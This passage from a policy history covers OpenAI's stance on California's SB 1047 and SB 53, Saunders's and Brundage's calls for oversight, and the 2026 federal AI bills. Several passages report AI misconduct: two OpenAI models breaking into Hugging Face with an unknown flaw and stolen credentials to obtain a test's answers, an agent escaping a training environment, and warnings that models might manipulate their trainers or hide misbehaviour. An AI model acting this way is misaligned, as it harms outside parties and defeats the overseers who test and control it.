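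An OpenAI spokesperson told TechCrunch that the former employees' letter was a "mischaracterization" of the company's position. That is hard to accept on the federal question, because Saunders and Kokotajlo acknowledged that OpenAI preferred federal action and explained why they thought it insufficient. The complaint is more convincing about their suggestion that OpenAI was not arguing in good faith. They had no direct evidence of Kwon's motives, and a company can honestly believe that fifty sets of state rules would be a bad way to govern AI.

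### Would developers leave?

Kwon wrote that SB 1047 would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. He also quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren's warning that companies might incorporate elsewhere "or simply not release models in California". Saunders and Kokotajlo called fears of an exodus "contrived". They and Wiener pointed out that the bill applied to anyone doing business in the state, wherever they were based.

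The threat to move therefore had no force, since a company that relocated to Texas and kept its Californian customers would have had the same duties as before, plus the cost of moving. The threat to withhold models was different, because a company that stopped doing business in California could escape the bill. The former employees replied that OpenAI had given similar warnings about the EU's AI Act and had stayed in Europe. That precedent is only fairly good. No large developer left Europe, but in July 2024 Meta said it would keep its next multimodal model out of the EU because of regulatory uncertainty. Delayed or missing products were a more realistic danger than companies leaving, though a company would probably hesitate to withhold its best model from the state where most of its staff and many of its customers live.

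### What Altman had asked for

Saunders and Kokotajlo accused Altman of repeatedly calling for AI regulation and then opposing it "when actual regulation is on the table". Their main evidence was his appearance before a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023.

Altman said in his opening statement that "regulatory intervention by governments will be critical" as models became more powerful (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). He was more specific in the written version (Altman, 2023, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*). He wanted companies to test their most powerful models before release, using both their own staff and outsiders, and to publish the results. To ensure this, he wrote, the US government "should consider" requiring a licence or registration to develop and release models above a certain level of capability. Under questioning, he proposed a US or global agency that could grant licences and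 "take that license away and ensure compliance with safety standards" (The Christian Science Monitor, 2023, *ChatGPT CEO to Congress*). Six days later, OpenAI called for an international authority that could inspect the most advanced systems and require audits, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

Altman was speaking to a federal body about federal and international rules, and he did not mention state law in his prepared testimony, so Kwon's preference for federal regulation is consistent with that testimony. The former employees also quoted Altman as saying that OpenAI would "aggressively support all regulation". The quotation comes from a 2015 email to Musk that became public through Musk's lawsuit. Altman wrote it before OpenAI existed, so it is a weak basis for holding him to a particular bill nine years later.

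Altman did not contradict himself about which government should regulate AI, but OpenAI's position on the contents of the rules is harder to explain. SB 1047 was milder than what Altman had described to the Senate, since a developer would not have needed anyone's permission to train or release a model. OpenAI opposed it, and by August 2024 was not pressing Congress for Altman's version either. The company endorsed only federal bills without binding rules. None of the three that Kwon named would have created a licence or a compulsory safety test, and he did not repeat Altman's request for one.

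### The incidents in the letter

Saunders and Kokotajlo listed several incidents to show that OpenAI had given the public no "reason for confidence". They began with the exit agreements, and Vox's documents support their account. They ended with the departure of safety researchers, quoting Leike. They noted that co-founders had left too, but didn't mention Schulman's friendlier farewell.

The most serious accusation was that the release of GPT-4 in India had been "in direct violation of OpenAI's internal safety procedures". This was the Bing test that Kokotajlo had blamed on Microsoft in June, and that Microsoft admitted running without review by the two companies' joint safety board. Saunders and Kokotajlo did not say who had released the model, so most readers would assume that OpenAI had. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) summarises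 a *New Yorker* investigation from April 2026, which dates the test to 2022 and says OpenAI had reportedly advised against it. The board's procedures were already in place by then, as they dated from 2021 according to Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023).

The incident is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI was reckless, and is more useful for judging how well the company's directors could oversee it. According to the same investigation, Altman did not mention the test at a board meeting, and the director McCauley heard about it informally afterwards. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* counts the episode among the red flags that led the board to fire Altman in 2023. The incident is also a good example of the former employees' point about voluntary commitments, because the joint board could not hold Microsoft to the agreed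 procedure.

Microsoft also bears much of the responsibility for the Bing chatbot that threatened users in early 2023. OpenAI supplied the model but warned Microsoft about the risks of releasing it so early, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*. SB 1047's main duties would not have applied to either release. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the bill's threshold.

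The security item on the list counts more heavily against OpenAI itself. In July 2024 the *New York Times* reported that a hacker had broken into the company's internal messaging system early in 2023 and stolen details about its technology. Executives told staff and the board in April 2023 but did not tell the public. In May 2023, in the same Senate testimony, Altman wrote that OpenAI maintained "strict internal security controls". The former employees also said that OpenAI had fired a colleague partly for raising security concerns. This matches Aschenbrenner's account of his dismissal, which the company disputes.

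### The employees' letter and the veto

The Assembly passed SB 1047 on 28 August and the Senate approved the final version the next day, leaving the decision to Newsom. On 9 September, current and former employees of AI companies published a statement supporting the bill, writing that it was "feasible and appropriate" for frontier companies to test whether their models could cause severe harm. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) counted around 120 signatories, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* counted 113 and, citing the San Francisco Standard, reported that 37 worked for companies that opposed the bill, including 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta.

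Some later summaries wrongly attribute all the signatures to OpenAI's staff, which greatly overstates how many of them signed. Fifteen people were a small fraction of a company with well over a thousand employees, so the statement is not evidence of what most of them thought. It does show that some current employees with equity were willing to oppose OpenAI's leadership on a specific law, when the company had only just stopped threatening the equity of departing critics.

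Saunders, Kokotajlo and Leike signed a letter supporting SB 1047. Leike went clearly further than he had in his resignation thread, but he was less isolated this time because Anthropic, his new employer, had already cautiously supported the bill.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In his veto message he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions without considering whether it was used in a high-risk setting.

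Newsom's first reason for the veto had some merit. A state agency could have changed the bill's computing threshold of 10^26 operations starting in 2027, but it could not have lowered the $100 million cost threshold, so the bill would have stopped covering models of a given ability as computing got cheaper. But that was a reason to fix the threshold, and the veto left both large and small models without rules. His second reason was weaker, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous regardless of how its other customers use it.

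Newsom vetoed the bill, as OpenAI wanted, but he didn't accept Kwon's main argument, that AI regulation should be left to the federal government. Zeff (2025), in *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*, writes that Newsom echoed the industry's worries about stifling the AI boom, and the governor did warn about curtailing innovation. But he agreed with Wiener that California had a role in regulating AI's national security risks, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act.

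### SB 53 and the first alleged violation

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to advise on frontier models. Wiener drew on their work for a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. Wiener's office said that SB 53 "codifies" the "voluntary commitments" made by companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which is largely what Saunders and Kokotajlo had wanted from SB 1047.

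SB 53 kept the 10^26 threshold but dropped the $100 million one, and it puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Wiener gave up the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, the shutdown requirement and the yearly outside audit. Penalties cannot exceed $1 million per violation. For a company that spent $200 million on training, that is a twentieth of the maximum penalty for a first violation under SB 1047.

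The whistleblower clauses survived in a narrower form. They protect only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Those employees can report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk even if the company has broken no law, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. SB 1047 would have protected an engineer on a product team who came across a danger by chance, but that engineer would now have to rely on other laws.

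OpenAI fought SB 53 less openly than it had fought SB 1047. In August 2025 Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, urged Newsom to treat companies as compliant with state rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or had a safety agreement with the federal government. After Newsom signed the bill, OpenAI welcomed it as a step towards harmony with federal rules. Anthropic had endorsed the bill before it passed.

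SB 53 took effect in January 2026. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation that OpenAI had broken the law, by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model that OpenAI had rated "high" risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's own framework required models with that rating to have safeguards against acting deceptively or against their developers' intentions, and that the company had released this one without them. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only if a model with high cyber ability could also work autonomously over long periods, and said it had no evidence that this one could. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

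The dispute concerns a document that OpenAI wrote and now interprets. SB 1047 would have required a protocol clear enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the company had followed it, and annual checks by an independent auditor. Ambiguous wording, which is part of OpenAI's defence under SB 53, would itself have been a problem for the company under SB 1047.

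## William Saunders's Senate testimony and Miles Brundage's departure, September and October 2024

On 17 September 2024, while Newsom was deciding whether to sign SB 1047, William Saunders made much the same case to Congress. He testified under oath to the Senate Judiciary subcommittee that had heard Altman ask for licences sixteen months earlier. Saunders had spent three years on alignment research at OpenAI, much of it under Leike, and had resigned that February. Five weeks after the hearing, Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI's executives and board on preparing for AGI, announced that he was leaving. Both wanted governments to do more, but only Saunders said he had lost faith in the company.

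### What Saunders told the senators

In *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, Saunders (2024) called it "plausible" that someone could build AGI "in as little as three years". He feared that such a system could carry out cyberattacks on its own or help people make new biological weapons. Developers need rigorous tests to detect these abilities. He said OpenAI had pioneered some of the tests but had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor".

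Saunders explained what he meant when Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, asked whether companies rewarded safety work. According to Hendrix's transcript, Saunders said that OpenAI often began telling customers a shipping date before deciding how much safety work to do, "subject to office politics". He did not name a launch, but Helen Toner, one of the directors who had fired Altman, gave an example at the same hearing. She said OpenAI had launched GPT-4o the day before a Google event that might have upstaged it, and people inside the company worried that OpenAI had not fully kept its safety commitments. Toner had left the board by then and was relying on public reports.

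Saunders's most alarming claim about OpenAI itself was that, for long periods, weaknesses in its security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers get around the access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. A foreign intelligence service would have needed to recruit only one of them. He gave no dates or technical details, and his inside knowledge ended in February 2024. But he was well placed to know, and the claim fits other public information about OpenAI's security in 2023, when a hacker got into its internal messages.

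Saunders also said that nobody knew how to keep AGI safe and under control. A more capable model might learn to manipulate the people who train it, or hide its misbehaviour until after release, and the Superalignment team that was supposed to prevent this no longer existed. But later in the hearing he said he believed people could make the technology safe, and that the worst problems would come if companies left preparation until the last minute.

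The day before the hearing, OpenAI had announced that its Safety and Security Committee would become independent and promised tighter security. The announcement did not settle whether OpenAI engineers could once have stolen GPT-4. Saunders told the senators, "OpenAI will say that they are improving", but he and others who had resigned doubted that the company would be ready in time.

Senator Josh Hawley read out Altman's 2023 assurance that OpenAI tested every new system extensively before release, and asked Toner whether it was accurate. She said one could accurately describe the company's work that way, but she worried about who decided how much testing was enough and what incentives they faced. Saunders's complaint was similar, since he gave OpenAI credit for its tests but objected to the deadlines.

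### His claims about o1

Saunders supported his forecast by citing o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, which OpenAI had released in preview five days earlier. He said OpenAI's new system had gone from failing to qualify for an international computer science competition to winning a gold medal, and had done better than he had as a teenager.

OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, reports a less impressive result. The company tested a version of o1 with extra training in programming on the problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. Under the contestants' rules, with ten hours for six problems and 50 submissions per problem, it scored 213 points, about the middle of the field. It passed the gold-medal threshold, with 362 points, only when OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem. Saunders left this condition out, and it matters a great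 deal because it gave the model 200 times as many attempts as a contestant gets. His claim was premature by less than a year, since in August 2025 an OpenAI system reached a gold-medal score at that year's olympiad within the ordinary limits.

Saunders was more accurate about biology. He said that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, and that it was the first system to show steps towards this kind of risk. OpenAI said the same about experts in the model's system card, the safety report published with it, and rated the risk "medium" for the first time in this category. But it added that the danger was limited because such experts already know a lot, and that o1 could not enable a novice to make a weapon, which takes practical laboratory skill. Senators who heard only Saunders's summary could easily have thought the model more dangerous than OpenAI's testers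 did.

### The three-year estimate in December 2026

At the end of the hearing, Saunders estimated "at least a 10% chance" of something catastrophically dangerous within about three years, or by around September 2027, though he thought it would probably take longer. If nothing of the sort happens by then, that will not prove the forecast wrong, because an event with a 10% chance usually does not happen.

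With nine months left, no company has announced a system that meets OpenAI's definition of AGI. But one of the dangers he described, an autonomous cyberattack, has already appeared in a mild form. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, two OpenAI models found an unknown software flaw that let them reach the open internet, and used stolen credentials to get into the company's production systems. They were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test OpenAI was giving them. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. Anthropic had also disclosed in June that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of its internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Given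 these developments, ten per cent now looks, if anything, a little low.

### What Saunders asked for

Saunders wanted Congress to give insiders a clear point of contact in government and legal protection for using it. He told Blumenthal that employees don't know which agency would understand a technical concern or could act on it. He said the protection should cover reports about risks to society as well as suspected crimes. He attached the Right to Warn letter to his testimony.

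He also wanted third-party testing before and after a model's release, with a duty to share the results. He called an independent oversight body and mandatory transparency important steps, both of which came from a framework that Blumenthal and Hawley had drafted. The framework also included licences for developers of high-risk AI, which Saunders did not ask for.

Saunders favoured tests that show when a model has reached a dangerous level of ability, with extra requirements only from that point. Companies had begun to adopt voluntary policies like this, but he expected them to come under pressure when a company had spent billions of dollars on a model and its safety staff still had doubts. He therefore wanted the government to set the requirements before anyone built such a model. He answered the common worry that rules would hold back innovation by arguing that a large AI disaster would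 harm the industry more, as Chernobyl had led countries to cut back nuclear power.

### Brundage's reasons for leaving

In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage described his post as close to a dream job. He had worked at OpenAI for more than six years, and his teams had started its programme of outside testers and led the work on its first system cards. He gave three reasons for leaving, which he said he could not easily rank.

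Brundage's first reason for leaving was to publish more freely. He accepted that a company may reasonably restrict what its researchers publish, and had helped write OpenAI's rules, but the constraints had become too much for him. He also wanted to be less biased and to be seen that way, because people rightly question policy ideas from someone with a financial stake in the industry. Finally, he had done much of what he set out to do at OpenAI. He had already told the executives and the board where he thought the company fell short, and believed he could do more from outside to prepare the rest of the world.

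Brundage then wrote his most quoted line, that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and said the same of the world at large. He did not think OpenAI's leadership would find this controversial, though it reads like an accusation out of context. He added that being ready today is a different question from being on track to be ready when it matters. He left the second question open, saying that it depended on safety culture, regulation and how hard the technical problems turned out to be. Saunders had already said that he doubted OpenAI would be ready in time.

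### Brundage's case for regulation

Brundage gave two main reasons why companies would not make AI safe enough by themselves. A company's interests differ from the public's, and companies cannot verify how careful their rivals are, so each assumes that the others will cut corners and feels pressure to do the same.

A made-up example shows why these are separate problems. Suppose thorough testing costs a lab $100 million. A lab that skips it can expect to lose $200 million through accidents, but if its rival tests, it also gets to market first and takes $150 million of the rival's business. Each lab loses $100 million if both test and $200 million if both skip. Yet each lab loses less by skipping, whatever its rival does. It loses $50 million instead of $100 million if the rival tests, and $200 million instead of $250 million if the rival skips. Both labs would gain from an agreement to test,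 but neither can rely on it without a way to check on the other.

Now suppose that strangers bear most of the harm from accidents, and a lab that skips testing expects to pay only $50 million itself. Both labs are better off if neither tests, so they won't want an agreement even if they can check on each other. Somebody who cares about the strangers, such as a government, has to require the testing.

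Brundage acknowledged that commercial incentives encourage some safety work, but thought it irresponsible to rely on them for risks that were new, or unlikely but very large. He expected that within a few years at most, dozens of companies would have systems capable of posing catastrophic risks. That left little time to build new institutions, so he was especially interested in using existing legal powers and in how Europe implemented its AI Act. He wanted Congress to fund the AI Safety Institute and the bureau that oversees exports of advanced chips. He also opposed treating AI as a race against autocratic countries because he thought this would encourage everyone to cut corners.

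### How far the two agreed

Brundage's post is much weaker evidence of a conflict between staff and leadership. He said that his remarks about companies neglecting safety were not about OpenAI in particular. He called recent appointments to its board "steps in the right direction" and thanked Altman and Kwon for comments on drafts of the post. OpenAI had offered his next project funding, early access to models and free use of its software, without asking to review his work before publication. He had not decided whether to accept.

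Brundage's friendly terms with OpenAI also limit what we can learn about the company from his post. He had given his criticisms to the executives and the board in private and did not repeat them, so his silence about particular failures doesn't mean he saw none. But his argument for regulation is hard to dismiss as a grievance, because he liked the company, recommended it to others, and still thought that it and its competitors needed outside rules.

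Saunders no longer trusted AI companies to make responsible decisions about AGI by themselves, and he told the senators he had not felt comfortable working for one that did not take the danger seriously enough. Brundage thought that most people who could work at OpenAI should, particularly on safety and security, because the law left much of the decision-making there to staff. Their views on government were fairly compatible. Saunders concentrated on who would inspect the companies and protect their employees, while Brundage wanted agencies with more money and expertise, and better ways for a company to prove it was being careful without revealing its secrets.

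Brundage criticized OpenAI more openly after he left. In March 2025 he accused it of rewriting the history of GPT-2, a language model it had released in stages in 2019 because it feared misuse. OpenAI now presented that caution as out of proportion to what the model could do. Brundage, who had worked on the release, replied that the staged release was consistent with the gradual approach OpenAI still claimed to follow. He also objected that the company seemed to want overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before acting, an attitude he considered very dangerous for advanced AI. In January 2026 he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of frontier AI companies. It proposes several levels of audit, and the highest would be rigorous enough to support agreements between countries.

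### OpenAI's position in 2026

By the summer of 2026, OpenAI's leaders were themselves making a version of Brundage's argument about verification. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement warning that AI might soon speed up its own development beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that no company or country could easily slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" to pace that development, but did not ask any company to slow down yet.

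A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved as *Pacing the Frontier* shows 1,134 signatories that day, 267 of them anonymous. They included two of OpenAI's senior leaders, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen, according to Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with the White House. In a more guarded statement, which Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the company said that the world would need to slow AI's advance if, "at some point in the future", development accelerated too much.

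In a September essay, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for pacing, and Altman backed the idea. Kanchwala, in *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, quotes Altman as saying that pacing means accepting slower progress than would otherwise be possible, but not "stopping". Altman said OpenAI would welcome a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, and was "excited by ideas like independent auditors". He also said companies need not wait for legislation. OpenAI, for example, had begun writing a "safety case", an argument that the work is safe to do, before training runs likely to make a model much more capable.

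OpenAI went further on 30 November, when Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to one that didn't.

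OpenAI said that in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment, it had paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". If that is true, OpenAI has done more than make promises. But a company that complains that pausing alone puts it at a disadvantage has a strong reason to want a regulator that can make its rivals pause too, and OpenAI's proposal did not include one.

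### The federal bills

By early December 2026, Congress was considering three serious bills on frontier AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Who would test the models | Conditions for release |
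|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The government must approve each advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

All three would provide most of the outside testing and oversight Saunders asked for, and the power to block a model goes beyond his written requests. However, a regulator inside a cabinet department is less independent than the body he had in mind. The SAFE AI Act improves on his idea of testing before and after release, because evaluators would examine models before a company used them internally. A duty to test before release would not have covered one of the two models that broke into Hugging Face, because it was a research prototype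 that OpenAI never meant to release.

Insiders still lack the federal protection he wanted. In August 2026, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch urged Congress in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* to pass such a law and make it broader than the existing proposals.

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, the kind Kwon had wanted to avoid in 2024. The original FRONTIER Act, from July 2026, would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, according to the newsletter Policy Gradients. The revised bill dropped this provision, but Jay Obernolte, the original bill's Republican sponsor, has not formally joined it. Of the three bills, only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer.

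Blumenthal and Hawley were also still pressing in September 2026 for a vote on their own bill for a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports that the House speaker, Mike Johnson, warned against smothering innovation and that President Trump called the fear of AI destroying humanity a hoax. The White House has since told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and officials had already made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 that summer. The government therefore does some of what Saunders asked for, but no law requires the next administration to continue.

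The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the act in January 2027, those measures would take effect in July 2028, ten months after Saunders's three years end.
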